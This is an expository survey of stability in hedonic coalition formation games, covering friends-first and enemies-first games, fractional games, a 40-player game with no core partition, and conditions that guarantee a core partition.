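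When weights are symmetric, players' preferences over pairs cannot form a cycle, but their preferences over larger coalitions can. For example, player 1 can prefer {1,2,3} to {5,6,1} while player 3 prefers {3,4,5} to {1,2,3} and player 5 prefers {5,6,1} to {3,4,5}.

Aziz and colleagues point out that giving player 6 a reason to stay out could stop {5,6,1} from forming. Suppose a seventh player has a weight of 12 with player 6 and −33 with everybody else. Then {1,2}, {3,4,5}, {6,7} is a strong equilibrium. Nobody will move into a group with someone they dislike. Among groups where nobody dislikes another member, {3,4,5} is best for players 3 and 4, and {6,7} is best for players 6 and 7. Players 1, 2 and 5 cannot gain unless player 3, 4, 6 or 7 moves.

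Some symmetric weights guarantee stability. *Coalition formation games with separable preferences* (Burani and Zwicker, 2003) gives sufficient conditions for core and Nash stable partitions, based on how the payoffs can be broken down into simpler components.

### When friends matter more than enemies

Dimitrov, Borm, Hendrickx and Sung (2006) found two classes of games that always have a core partition, even if the weights are not symmetric. In both, each player divides the others into friends and enemies, and a player's friend may regard that player as an enemy.

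In a friends-first game, players prefer the group with more friends and, if the number of friends is the same, the one with fewer enemies. With n players, giving each friend a value of n and each enemy a value of −1 produces these preferences, since one friend then outweighs all possible enemies.

In the friendship graph, an arrow runs from each player to each of their friends. The graph's strongly connected components form a core partition. Two players belong to the same component if following arrows can lead from each of them to the other. A computer can find these components quickly.

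Suppose some coalition S that is not a component tries to break away. Arrows between components never form a cycle, so at least one component C with members in S has no arrows to the other components with members in S.

1. If S contains only part of C, some member of that part has a friend in the rest of C, because arrows connect all of C. This player loses that friend and finds no new friends in S, so they are worse off.
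2. If S contains all of C, it must also contain other players. The members of C regard all of these as enemies. They keep the friends they had but get more enemies, so they too are worse off.

Since every such coalition has a member who would lose, no coalition blocks the partition even weakly. It is therefore in the strict core.

The proof does not require all friends to be equally valuable. Klaus, Klijn and Özbilen (2023), in *Core Stability and Strategy-Proofness in Hedonic Coalition Formation Problems with Friend-Oriented Preferences*, assume only that an extra enemy always makes a player worse off and that an extra friend always makes them better off, however many enemies come too. They also show that any other core partition must subdivide the components. If some member of a group cannot reach another by following arrows within the group, then some part of the group has no arrows to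 the rest. The members of that part can leave together and get rid of enemies without losing any friends.

Core partitions of this kind need not be strong equilibria. Suppose player 1's only friend is 2, player 2's is 3, player 3's is 1, and player 4's is 1. The components are {1,2,3} and {4}, and they form the only core partition, because no smaller group of two or more is strongly connected and players 1, 2 and 3 would rather be together than each be alone. But player 4 would like to join player 1, and under free entry nobody can prevent it. The group of all four is Nash stable, since anyone who left on their own would lose a friend, but players 1, 2 and 3 would all gain by leaving together. The game therefore has a Nash stable partition and a core partition but no strong equilibrium.

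Even a Nash stable partition may not exist, as in the earlier two-player game where a wants to be with b but b prefers to be alone. Deciding whether a friends-first game has a Nash stable partition is NP-complete, according to *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* (2022).

One-sided friendships are the source of these problems. If friendship is mutual, the components are the connected parts of the friendship graph, so each player has all their friends in their own group. Aziz and Brandl prove that a super strong equilibrium then exists, and these groups provide one. Consider any joint deviation:

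- If it separates two friends, at least one of them has moved, because players who share a group and do not move stay together. That player had all their friends before and now has fewer, so they are worse off.
- If it separates no friends, every old group is still in one piece, since chains of friends hold it together. A deviator can only have acquired new companions, and these are all enemies.

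So every deviator whose group changed under the second case is worse off, and under the first case at least one deviator is.

Players may also be neutral towards each other. Klaus and colleagues show that the components still form a core partition, but the strict core can be empty. Suppose that players 1 and 3 are enemies who both regard player 2 as a friend, while player 2 is neutral towards both and so has no reason to refuse either. If 2 is paired with 1, the coalition {2,3} weakly blocks, and if 2 is paired with 3, {1,2} does. Both coalitions also weakly block when everybody is alone and when all three are together.

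### When enemies matter more than friends

In an enemies-first game, players prefer the group with fewer enemies and, if the number of enemies is the same, the one with more friends. A friend is worth 1 and an enemy −n. Anyone who has an enemy in their group would rather be alone, so every group in a core partition consists of mutual friends.

The groups in a core partition must therefore be cliques, which are sets of players who are all friends with one another. Repeatedly forming a group from a largest clique among the remaining players produces a core partition. Varricchio, in *Lecture 26*, explains why no coalition blocks the result. A blocking coalition would have to be a clique, and members of the first group would join it only if it were larger than their own, but no larger clique exists. Once they are ruled out, the second group is a largest clique among the players who are left,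 so the same reasoning applies to it and to each later group.

The two classes can lead to different partitions of the same players. Suppose that players 1, 2 and 3 are all mutual friends, as are 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. If players prioritize having friends, all five form one group. Player 5 would prefer to be alone with player 4, but 4 does not want to lose player 3. If players prioritize avoiding enemies, the groups are {1,2,3} and {4,5}, since player 4 would have two enemies in a group with 1, 2 and 3. This second partition is also harder to compute in general, because finding a largest clique is NP-hard.

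An enemies-first game with one-sided friendships may have no strong equilibrium, and the two-player chase is again an example. Aziz and Brandl prove that a strong equilibrium exists if friendship is mutual. They choose a partition into cliques whose sizes, sorted from largest to smallest, form the lexicographically largest possible list. In fact, any partition produced by repeatedly removing a largest clique is a strong equilibrium in these mutual-friendship games.

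To see why, suppose some players profitably deviate from it. Let C be the first group formed that contains a deviator i, and let T be i's new group.

1. The deviators in T have no enemies there, or they would not have gained. The other members of T all come from one old group, so they are friends with one another. T is therefore a clique, and it is larger than C because i has gained.
2. If T has no members from groups formed before C, all its members were still available when C formed. The procedure would have chosen T instead of C.
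3. If T has a member from an earlier group, it contains that whole group, because nobody left it. T also contains i, so it is a larger clique than that earlier group, and the procedure would have chosen T instead.

Unlike in friends-first games, this equilibrium need not be super strong, and the strict core can be empty even if friendship is mutual. For example, suppose player 2 is friends with players 1 and 3, who are enemies. Player 2 is equally happy with either, so whichever is left out can form a weakly blocking pair with player 2.

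The problem with one-sided friendships disappears if groups can refuse newcomers. Aziz and Brandl show that every enemies-first game has a partition in which no set of players can all gain by moving together without making someone in a group they join worse off. In friends-first games, the partition into strongly connected components has the same property because it is in the strict core.

### Players who care about their friends' happiness

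In altruistic hedonic games, players also care how happy their friends are. Rothe and Schlotter (2025), in *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, study a model in which friendship is mutual and each player starts with the friends-first value of a group, n for each friend and −1 for each enemy. The model then combines this with the values of the player's friends in the same group, using either their average or their minimum. There are three versions:

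- **Selfish first:** players consider their friends' values only to break ties in their own.
- **Equal treatment:** players give their own value and their friends' values the same weight.
- **Altruistic treatment:** players consider their friends' values first and use their own to break ties.

In the selfish-first version, the connected components of the friendship graph are still a strong equilibrium. Any deviation that changes the deviators' groups lowers at least one deviator's own value, so tie-breaking cannot make the deviation profitable.

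Equal treatment can eliminate the equilibrium. In Rothe and Schlotter's five-player example, a, b and c are friends with one another, d is friends with b and c, and e is friends only with d. Suppose each player's payoff is the lowest value among themselves and their friends in the group.

| Group | Own values | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c,d,e} | 8, 14, 14, 14, 2 | 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 |
| {a,b,c,d} | 9, 15, 15, 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
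| {a,b,c} | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| {b,c,d} | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| {d,e} | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Altruism of this kind can make players abandon an unhappy friend. If the players cared only about their own values, the group of all five would be a super strong equilibrium. But with these payoffs, a, b, c and d block it by leaving without e. Player d gives up a friend, and d's own value drops from 14 to 9, but d's payoff still rises because e's low value no longer counts once e is outside the group.

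The game has no strong equilibrium. Players a, b and c block any partition in which all three get less than 10, and the only groups that give any of them 10 or more are {a,b,c} and {b,c,d}. If {a,b,c} forms, d gets at most 5 and can get 9 by joining. If {b,c,d} forms, a gets at most 0 and can also get 9 by joining. In both cases, the newcomer reduces the others' payoffs from 10 to 9.

The partition {{a,b,c},{d,e}} is in the core, because a, b and c cannot do better than in {a,b,c}, and d and e cannot do better than in {d,e} without a, b or c. Rothe and Schlotter prove that checking whether a given partition is in the core is hard under both equal and altruistic treatment. They list the difficulty of deciding whether a core partition exists as an open problem.

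## Groups whose payoff is an average

When payoffs are sums and no weight is negative, a single group of all the players is stable, because an extra companion never lowers anyone's payoff. A member of a political party, however, may care about the share of the party that agrees with them, so every member who disagrees makes the party less attractive. When payoffs are averages like this, positive symmetric weights do not guarantee a stable outcome.

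In a fractional hedonic game, a player's payoff is the sum of their values for the other members of their group divided by the group's size, counting the player (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, *Fractional Hedonic Games*, 2018). In a modified fractional hedonic game, the divisor is the size minus one, so the payoff is the player's average value for their companions. A player alone gets 0 in both. The values, or weights, are symmetric in this section unless stated otherwise.

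On the earlier path a–b–c–d with weights 3, 1 and 3, everybody likes the group of all four best if payoffs are sums. In the fractional game, the pair {a,b} blocks this group, because a gets 3/4 and b gets (3 + 1)/4 = 1 in the group of four, while each gets 3/2 in the pair. The pair also blocks in the modified game, where a gets 1 and b gets 4/3 in the group of four, while each gets 3 in the pair. In both games, the partition {a,b}, {c,d} gives every player their highest possible payoff, so it is a strong equilibrium.

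### When a newcomer does harm

Suppose a player's values for the members of their group of size m add up to V. If a newcomer whom the player values at v joins, the player's fractional payoff changes from V/m to (V + v)/(m + 1), which is an increase exactly when v is greater than the player's current payoff, V/m. In modified games, a newcomer must also be valued above the current payoff to raise it, if the group already has at least two members.

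With non-negative weights, the group of all players is still Nash stable, because a player who leaves alone gets 0. With negative weights, there may be no Nash stable partition even if the weights are symmetric, although symmetric weights guarantee one when payoffs are sums. Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj (2020) give a four-player example in *Stable outcomes in modified fractional hedonic games*. Player 2 has weight 10 with player 1, 10 with player 3 and 1 with player 4. Players 1 and 3 have a large negative weight with each other, so they stay apart, and all other weights are 0. Player 4 gains only from player 2, so 4 always follows 2. If 2 and 4 are alone together, player 1 joins them. Player 2 then gets 11/2 and leaves to join player 3 for a payoff of 10, and player 4 follows again. If payoffs were sums, player 2 would stay, because 11 is more than 10. The example also works if we divide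 by the full group size.

A fractional game may have no strong equilibrium even if all links have weight 1. In one example, three leaders are all friends with one another, and each has a follower with no other friends. A follower who is apart from their leader gets 0 and gains by joining them, so in any Nash stable partition every leader is with their follower. Each leader then gets exactly 1/2, whether the six players form three pairs, a pair and a group of four, or one group. But the three leaders can form their own group and get 2/3 each, after which the followers gain by joining them. The game therefore has no 3-equilibrium, and so no strong equilibrium. It does have a core partition, with the leaders together and the followers alone, because the core lets followers join a group only if its existing members also gain.

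According to Monaco and colleagues, *On the Price of Stability of Fractional Hedonic Games*, by Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, shows that even a 2-equilibrium can fail to exist when all links have weight 1.

### Forty players without a core partition

For some time, researchers did not know whether every fractional game with symmetric values of 0 or 1 has a core partition. *Fractional Hedonic Games: Individual and Group Stability* (Brandl, Brandt and Strobel, 2015) gives a counterexample with 40 players. A version with 15 players and larger values is easier to follow.

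The 15 players are a₁ to a₅, b₁ to b₅ and c₁ to c₅. We count the numbers in a circle, so that 1 follows 5. The links are:

- Each a has a link of weight 5 to the c with the same number.
- Each a has links of weight 4 to the b with the same number and the b before it. For example, a₁ has links to b₁ and b₅.
- Each c has a link of weight 4 to the b two places before it. For example, c₁ has a link to b₄.

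These weights produce circular preferences. An a prefers a group with both of its b's (8/3) to a pair with its c (5/2). A b prefers a pair with its c (2) to sharing an a with another b (4/3). A c prefers a pair with its a (5/2) to a pair with its b (2).

Suppose the groups are {b₅,a₁,b₁}, {b₄,c₁} and the pairs {a₂,c₂}, {a₃,c₃}, {a₄,c₄} and {a₅,c₅}, while b₂ and b₃ are alone. Three coalitions then block in turn:

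| Blocking coalition | Gains with 15 players | Gains with 40 players |
|---|---|---|
| a₃, b₂, b₃ | a₃: from 5/2 to 8/3; b₂ and b₃: from 0 to 4/3 | from 5/6 to 6/7; from 1/2 to 4/7 |
| b₁, c₃ | b₁: from 4/3 to 2; c₃: from 0 to 2 | from 4/7 to 4/5; from 2/3 to 4/5 |
| a₁, c₁ | both: from 2 to 5/2 | both: from 4/5 to 5/6 |

Afterwards, b₄ and b₅ are alone, a₃ is with b₂ and b₃, c₃ is with b₁, and every other a is with its c. This is the original partition shifted two places around the circle, so the players return to the original partition after 15 moves.

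In the 40-player game, three mutual friends replace each a and each c, and two friends replace each b. If two of the original players had a link, everyone who replaces one is friends with everyone who replaces the other. Every link now has weight 1, and the last column of the table gives the payoffs.

The proof that no other partition is stable first shows that each a-trio and each c-trio must stay together. An a-trio and its c-trio are six mutual friends who can always get 5/6 each by forming a group, which rules out most ways of splitting them. If every a-trio is with its c-trio, the b-pairs get at most 1/2, and an a-trio blocks with both of its b-pairs. Otherwise some a-trio is with its b-pairs, and ruling out the other possibilities leaves only the partition above or a rotation of it.

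The example fails if we remove one of the two players at b₂. The a₃-trio would then get only 5/6 from joining b₂ and b₃, no more than it has already, and the starting partition is in the core. Aziz and colleagues say it is unclear whether a smaller example exists. They also report that Weese, Hayashi and Nishikawa sampled 10 million symmetric fractional games with arbitrary weights and found a core partition in every one, so games without one may be rare in practice.

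### Friendship graphs that guarantee a core partition

When all values are 0 or 1, the game is a graph of friendships. Aziz and colleagues prove that a fractional game has a core partition if its graph is of one of these kinds:

- Nobody has more than two friends.
- The graph has no cycles of three or four players. This includes all forests.
- The players belong to two camps with friendships only between the camps, and everybody can be paired with a friend.
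- The players belong to two or more types, and two players are friends exactly if their types differ.

Aziz and colleagues call the last kind of game "Bakers and Millers". A miller wants many bakers nearby to buy flour and few competing millers, and a baker wants the reverse. A player's payoff is the share of their group that is of a different type.

The partition that puts everyone in one group is always in the core of such a game. If a coalition blocked it, each type in the coalition would have a smaller share there than in the whole population. But the shares within the coalition add up to 1, and the shares of those same types in the population add up to at most 1, so they cannot all be smaller. For the same reason, if one type's share falls, another's must rise, so the partition is also in the strict core. It is also a strong equilibrium, because deviators have no other group to join.

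More generally, a partition is in the strict core if and only if every group has the same proportions of types as the population. With 4 bakers and 10 millers, one group of 14 is in the strict core, and so is a split into two groups of 2 bakers and 5 millers each.

The argument for two camps is similar. If every player is paired with a friend, each gets 1/2. In any other group, players from the camp with more members in that group are friends with at most half of it, so they cannot gain.

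For graphs without short cycles, Aziz and colleagues divide the players into stars, each with one player at the centre who is friends with all the others. They choose the division that makes the lowest payoff as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This method fails for some graphs with cycles of four. With 4 bakers and 10 millers, the method gives two bakers two millers each and the other two bakers three each. The two bakers with two millers each can then form a group with five of the six millers in the larger stars, which raises the bakers' payoffs from 2/3 to 5/7 and the millers' from 1/4 to 2/7. It is an open question whether every graph with two camps has a core partition.

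### Why dividing by one less changes the answer

In a fractional game, a group of m mutual friends gives each member (m − 1)/m, so larger groups of friends are better. In a modified game, each member gets 1 whatever the group's size. The example of three leaders with followers therefore has a strong equilibrium in the modified game. If each leader pairs up with their follower, everyone gets 1, and the leaders would gain nothing by forming a group together.

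In a modified game, no player can get more than the weight of their heaviest link, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Monaco and colleagues use this to show that a core partition always exists, even with negative weights. They pair the two players with the heaviest positive link, set them aside, and repeat until no two remaining players have a positive link. The first pair already get the most they can, so they will not join a blocking coalition. Players in each later pair could do better only with someone from an earlier pair. The players left over cannot gain from one another.

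Demeulemeester and Peters (2024), in *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games*, show how far this argument extends. They consider games in which a player's payoff in a group of size m is the sum of their values times a positive factor α(m). The factor is 1 for sums, 1/m for fractional games and 1/(m − 1) for modified games. A core partition always exists if, for every m ≥ 2,

(m − 1) · α(m) ≤ α(2).

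The left side is each member's payoff in a group of m where all links have weight 1, and the right side is each member's payoff in a pair. The condition therefore means that a larger group with equal links is never better than a pair. Modified games satisfy it with equality, but fractional games violate it because (m − 1)/m is greater than 1/2 for every m ≥ 3.

Free entry makes stability harder. Suppose player 1 has a link of weight 1 to player 2 and a link of weight 0.1 to player 3, who has no other links. In a modified game, players 1 and 2 get 1 each as a pair. Player 3 would then join them, lowering player 1's payoff to 0.55 and player 2's to 0.5. Players 1 and 2 would respond by leaving together. No partition withstands both kinds of move, so the game has no 2-equilibrium. The same is true for any positive second weight, however small.

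If both links had weight 1, player 3's arrival would leave player 1's payoff at 1, and player 1 would have no reason to leave. Monaco and colleagues prove that when all links have weight 1, a modified game always has a strong equilibrium. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Some partition with the highest possible welfare consists only of pairs of friends, trios of mutual friends, and players on their own. Everybody in a pair or trio gets 1, the most anyone can get.
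2. The players on their own are not friends with one another or with anybody in a trio, or a different partition would have higher welfare. If they have friends at all, those friends are in pairs.
3. Let these players join pairs that contain a friend. All who join the same pair must be friends with the same member, the hub, since otherwise the group could split into two pairs and raise welfare. The hub still gets 1, and each of the others gets 1/(m − 1) in a group of m.
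4. From then on, only players who are not hubs can gain, and only by moving to a hub with a smaller group. This is a congestion game in which each player uses one resource and crowding hurts. As shown earlier, every Nash equilibrium of such a game is strong.

The resulting strong equilibrium still has the highest possible welfare, since a hub and its companions get 2 in total, as a pair does.

The links must benefit both sides. Suppose players 1 and 2 are friends, and player 3 likes player 2 but nobody likes player 3. Then player 3 follows player 2 everywhere, and players 1 and 2 keep leaving together, so no grouping is a strong Nash equilibrium.

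The table shows when symmetric weights guarantee each kind of stability. Wherever a strong equilibrium may not exist, there may not even be a 2-equilibrium.

| Payoff | Weights | Core partition | Nash equilibrium | Strong equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional | 0 or 1 | not always | always | not always |
| Fractional | non-negative | not always | always | not always |
| Fractional | any | not always | not always | not always |
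| Modified | 0 or 1 | always | always | always |
| Modified | non-negative | always | always | not always |
| Modified | any | always | not always | not always |

### Relaxing the core

Large coalitions are hard to organise, and players may not bother to move for a tiny gain. *Relaxed Core Stability in Fractional Hedonic Games* (Fanelli, Monaco and Moscardelli, 2021) therefore weakens the core in two ways. A partition is q-size core stable if no coalition of at most q players blocks it. It is k-improvement core stable if no coalition would give every member more than k times their current payoff.

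Every fractional game with non-negative weights has a 2-size core stable partition, and those with values of 0 and 1 also have a 3-size core stable one. Players reach such a partition from any starting point if coalitions of the permitted size keep deviating.

Pairing players by their heaviest links also works here, up to a factor of almost 2. If two players pair up over a link of weight w, each gets w/2. Neither could get more than w(n − 1)/n in any group of players who are still available, where n is the total number of players. So every coalition has a member who can improve by a factor of at most 2(n − 1)/n. When link weights are all 0 or 1, Fanelli and colleagues lower the guaranteed factor to 3/2.

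Demeulemeester and Peters connect the two relaxations by proving a conjecture of Fanelli and colleagues. In a fractional game, if no coalition of up to q players blocks a partition, then no coalition of any size can multiply all its members' payoffs by more than q/(q − 1). For instance, if no coalition of up to ten players blocks a partition, then no coalition can raise every member's payoff by more than about 11%. The theorem does not establish that such a partition exists.

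A larger coalition can have less to gain than a smaller one. Suppose everybody has a payoff of 1, all weights are whole numbers, and no coalition of three or fewer players blocks. Then no link can have a weight above 2, and no three players can all be joined by links of weight 2, since each would get 4/3. Four players can still get 5/4 each if links of weight 2 join them in a ring and links of weight 1 run across it. Among any five players, at least one has at most two links of weight 2 and so gets at most 6/5.

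In the 40-player game, the starting partition is almost in the core. Of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible coalitions, only the one in the first row of the table blocks it, and the a₃-trio gains less than 3% from blocking. If players moved only for gains of at least 3%, the partition would be stable. It also easily meets the standard of *ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (2023), which allows a small fraction ε of all coalitions to block. But one blocking coalition can break up a partition if its members can find one another, so this standard makes most sense when coalitions form more or less at random.

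Another approach is to restrict who can deviate together. In *Local Core Stability in Simple Symmetric Fractional Hedonic Games*, Carosi, Monaco and Moscardelli consider games with values of 0 and 1 in which only cliques can block. A stable partition then always exists. Repeatedly removing a largest clique produces one, as in the enemies-first games, because members of a larger clique get a higher payoff. In the 40-player game, this puts every a-trio with its c-trio and leaves each b-pair alone. An a-trio and its two b-pairs would still all gain by forming a group, but that group cannot block because the two b-pairs are not friends with each other, so it is not a clique.

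## Conditions on preferences that guarantee a core partition

Many of the games in the earlier sections that have no core partition contain a circle of preferences. In Woeginger's three-player example, a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, c prefers a to b, and only pairs are worth forming. Whichever pair forms, one of its members leaves to join the third player.

Circular preferences do not always rule out a core partition. At Woeginger's round table, where players prefer their left neighbour to their right one, five players have no core partition, but four do, because they can split into two pairs. Garrido-Lucero and Laraki (2025), in *General Matching Games*, credit Tan with the exact condition for games in which only pairs can form. Tan arranges the players in rings so that each prefers the next player in the ring to the previous one, and no two players prefer each other to the players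 before them. A ring may also consist of a pair or a single player. If nobody is indifferent between two partners, such an arrangement always exists. A core partition then exists if and only if no ring has an odd number of three or more players, because such a ring always leaves somebody over when it splits into pairs, while an even ring does not.

When groups can be larger than pairs, there are several ways to rule out harmful circles.

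### Groups that all their members like best

A group S within a set of players V is a top coalition of V if each member of S likes S at least as much as any other group within V that includes that member. A game has the top-coalition property if every set of players has a top coalition. Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, introduced this property and showed that it guarantees a core partition. Forming a top coalition of all the players, setting it aside, and repeating this with the remaining players until nobody is left produces such a partition.

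To see why this works, suppose a coalition T blocks the result. Let S be the first group formed that shares a member with T. All members of T were still available when S formed, so the shared member likes S at least as much as T and would not gain by moving to T.

Some earlier proofs used this procedure, including the one that repeatedly removes a largest clique in enemies-first games. It also applies to partnerships that divide their output equally, which Farrell and Scotchmer studied in 1988. All partners want the highest output per head, so the group that produces it is a top coalition. More generally, a top coalition exists whenever a single ranking of all groups agrees with every player's own ranking. Woeginger calls this condition the common ranking property.

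A weaker version of the property also guarantees a core partition. The members of a weak top coalition fall into tiers, and those in the first tier must like the coalition best. A member of a later tier may prefer another coalition, but only if it includes someone from an earlier tier.

In the earlier three-player game with symmetric weights of 2, 2 and −1, player 2 likes the group of all three best, while players 1 and 3 would each rather be in a pair with player 2. No group is therefore a top coalition of the three players, but the group of three is a weak top coalition with player 2 in the first tier, because players 1 and 3 cannot form the pairs they prefer without player 2. The proof changes only slightly. In the first group that shares a member with T, nobody in the first tier would join T, so nobody in the second tier can gain from T, and the same reasoning applies to each later tier.

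Sönmez and colleagues also showed that some natural restrictions are not enough. The core can be empty in additively separable games, as in the symmetric six-player game of the section on negative weights. It can also be empty when players care only about the size of their group. Six players can reproduce the three-player circle in this way:

| Players | Favourite size | Second choice | Third choice |
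|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| b | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| c₁, c₂, c₃ | 5 | 4 | 1 |

All other sizes are worse than being alone. A group of three must therefore consist of both a's and b, a group of four must consist of b and the c's, and a group of five must consist of the a's and c's. Any two of these groups overlap, so only one can form. If the group of three forms, b and the c's block. If the group of four forms, the a's and c's block. If the group of five forms, the a's and b block.

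### Pairs, trios and larger groups

If only pairs can form and weights are symmetric, a core partition always exists. The two players with the heaviest positive link are a top coalition, so pairing players by heaviest link first produces a core partition, as it does in modified fractional games.

The same method works if players are points in space and each prefers the nearest partner, but it does not extend to trios. Woeginger reports an example by Arkin and colleagues in which no core partition exists when players in a plane must form trios and each wants the total distance to their two companions to be small.

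*Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size* (Levinger, Hazon and colleagues, 2023) studies groups of at most k players with symmetric, non-negative weights. In its example, travellers want to share a car with as many friends as possible, but each car has limited room. Without the limit, everyone could travel together and nobody would want to leave.

If all links have weight 1 and k = 3, Levinger and colleagues prove that a core partition always exists. A version of the earlier potential arguments shows why. Rank partitions by the number of links within groups, and break ties in favour of the partition with more trios of mutual friends. Every blocking coalition then leads to a higher-ranked partition:

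1. **A pair** blocks only if neither member had a friend in their group. It adds a link and breaks none.
2. **A trio with two links** gives two of its members a payoff of 1, so they had no friends with them before. The middle member had at most one. The three now have two links, where they had at most one.
3. **A trio of mutual friends** gives each member 2, so each had at most one friend before. The trio has three links, and its members had at most three before. If the number of links stays the same, there is now one more trio of mutual friends. No old trio of this kind breaks up, because its members already have the highest possible payoff.

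This argument fails when cars seat four (k = 4). Four mutual friends might each leave a different trio of mutual friends to share a car. Each would then ride with three friends instead of two, but together they would lose eight friendship links within cars and gain only six. Whether the core can be empty for k > 3 is an open question. Levinger and colleagues simulated over 100 million games, and a simple heuristic found a core partition in every one.

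Unequal weights can make the core empty even for k = 3. A 12-player example starts from the six-player game in which players 1, 3 and 5 are guests and players 2, 4 and 6 are hosts. It replaces every negative weight with 0, but the trios {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {5,6,1} still give their members 10, 11 and 9, in the order listed. It also adds two assistants for each host, linked to their host with weight 4 and to each other with weight 5.

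1. A host's two assistants stay together. If they were apart, each would get at most 4, and they could get 5 as a pair.
2. A host can therefore get 8 from both assistants, or 11 from the two guests the host likes. A host with less than 8 would block with the assistants, who would each get 9.
3. If all three hosts are with their assistants, the guests get at most 8 from one another, and {1,2,3} blocks.
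4. If {1,2,3} has formed, player 5 has no guest or host to join and gets 0, while player 4 gets 8. Then {3,4,5} blocks, since player 3 goes from 9 to 10. In the same way, {5,6,1} blocks after {3,4,5} has formed, and {1,2,3} blocks after {5,6,1}.

The result for equal weights also holds when every group must have exactly three members. McKay and Manlove (2021) prove in *The Three-Dimensional Stable Roommates Problem with Additively Separable Preferences* that a stable division into trios exists if all values are symmetric and either 0 or 1. If one player can value another without being valued in return, a stable division may not exist.

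### Players in a row or on a tree

Another approach limits which coalitions can form and allows any preferences over them. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) show that a core partition always exists if the players can be ordered in a line so that they accept only coalitions without gaps. For example, parties on a left–right scale might refuse any coalition that skips a party between two of its members. The result also holds under the weaker condition that whenever some coalition blocks a partition, a coalition without gaps blocks it too.

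Igarashi and Elkind (2016), in *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication*, consider players in a communication graph who can form a group only if links within the group connect all its members. They credit Le Breton and colleagues and Demange with the central theorem that a core partition exists for all possible preferences if and only if the graph has no cycles, as in a row or any other tree.

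Demange's proof resembles the backward induction used earlier for coordination games on trees. It takes one player as the root and defines the branch of a player i as i together with the players further out from i.

1. Starting with the outermost players, find a guaranteed group G(i) for each player i. It is i's favourite among the connected groups that include i, lie within i's branch and give every other member j at least as much as G(j). Being alone always qualifies, so G(i) exists.
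2. Form the root's guaranteed group. Then form the guaranteed group of each player just outside it, and continue outwards until everybody has a group. Each player i is now at least as well off as in G(i).
3. Suppose that a connected coalition T blocks this partition, and let i be its member nearest the root. Every other member j prefers T to their current group, and so to G(j). T was therefore one of the groups from which i could choose G(i). So i likes G(i) at least as much as T and cannot gain.

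Igarashi and Elkind give an example with three parties, in which the left and right can ally only if the centre joins them. The left values the centre at 1 and the right at −2, the centre values the left at 2 and the right at 0, and the right values the centre at 2 and the left at 0. With the right as the root, the left's guaranteed group is the left alone, and the centre's is an alliance with the left, which the centre values at 2. The right could match that only in an alliance of all three, which the left would refuse. So the left and centre form an alliance, and the right stays alone. This partition is in the core but is not a strong equilibrium, since the right would gain by joining the other two. The game has no Nash stable partition.

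If the communication graph has a cycle, some preferences leave the core empty. To construct them, one can divide the cycle into three blocks of consecutive players and let each block act like one player in the three-player circle. Any two blocks are connected, so they can form a group, but the third block can always persuade one of them to leave.

On a graph without cycles, some core partition is also individually stable, which means that no single player can gain by moving to a group whose members all accept the newcomer. Igarashi and Elkind prove this by changing how players break ties. When a player is indifferent between a group and a larger group that contains it, they make the player prefer the larger one. A core partition for these new preferences is also a core partition for the original ones. If a player could gain by joining a group that accepts them, every member of the enlarged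 group would prefer it under the new preferences, so the enlarged group would block the partition.

### Preferences that pairs of players share

Pycia (2010), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, studies when a core partition exists in every situation within a range, for example for every output that each group might produce. Two players have aligned preferences if they agree on the ranking of all groups that contain them both, except the group of all players. Pycia considers settings in which any three players can form a group, or every firm can hire at least two workers. The range of situations must also be rich enough that, roughly, a player can rank one group differently while everyone's ranking of the other groups stays the same. Under these conditions, a core partition exists in every situation if and only if every two players have aligned preferences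 in every situation.

Alignment rules out the three-player circle if there are at least four players. Suppose a prefers ab to ac, b prefers bc to ab, and c prefers ac to bc. By richness, there is a situation with the same preferences over pairs in which a ranks abc between ab and ac.

1. Player a prefers ab to abc, so b must agree.
2. Player b prefers bc to ab and therefore to abc, so c must prefer bc to abc.
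3. Player a prefers abc to ac, so c must agree.
4. Player c therefore prefers bc to ac, which contradicts the assumption.

If preferences contain no circles, a search for a top coalition can start from any group. Whenever a member prefers another group, the search moves to that group. Returning to an earlier group would complete a circle, so the search must end at a group that all its members like best. Pycia's 2012 supplement to the paper shows that a set of preferences fits into a rich, aligned range if and only if it contains no circle of any length. In a circle of two, two players rank two groups they could share in opposite order. Alignment does not cover the group of all players, so that group needs separate treatment.

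The theorem helps determine which ways of sharing output lead to stable groups. Suppose i and j can produce 30 as a pair, or 60 with k. For i and k, utility equals the amount of money received, while for j it is the square root of that amount.

| Sharing rule | Shares of i and j in the pair | Shares of i, j and k in the trio | Do i and j agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 15, 15 | 20, 20, 20 | yes: both prefer the trio |
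| Nash bargaining | 20, 10 | 24, 12, 24 | yes: both prefer the trio |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 18.5, 11.5 | 24.9, 10.3, 24.9 | no: j prefers the pair |

Nash bargaining maximises the product of the members' utilities. Here it always gives i twice as much as j, so the group that is better for one is better for the other. With other concave utility functions the proportions can vary, but all members of a group have the same ratio of utility to marginal utility. This ratio rises with a player's share, so everyone prefers the group where it is highest, and the common ranking property holds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each member the same fraction of the utility they would get from the whole output, and players can then disagree about which group is better. Pycia's theorem implies that under this rule no core partition exists for some outputs.

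A single game can have a core partition without alignment. In additively separable games with positive weights, for example, the coalition of all players is stable even when two players disagree about which small coalition is better.

### A condition that is both necessary and sufficient

Iehlé (2007) shows in *The core-partition of a hedonic game* that a core partition exists exactly when the game is pivotally balanced. The definition starts by choosing one or more pivotal players in every possible group. A family of groups is balanced for this choice if we can assign a positive weight to each group in the family so that, for every player, the weights of the groups in which that player is pivotal add up to 1. The game is pivotally balanced if we can choose the pivotal players so that, for every balanced family, there is a partition in which each player is at least as well off as in one of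 the family's groups that contain them.

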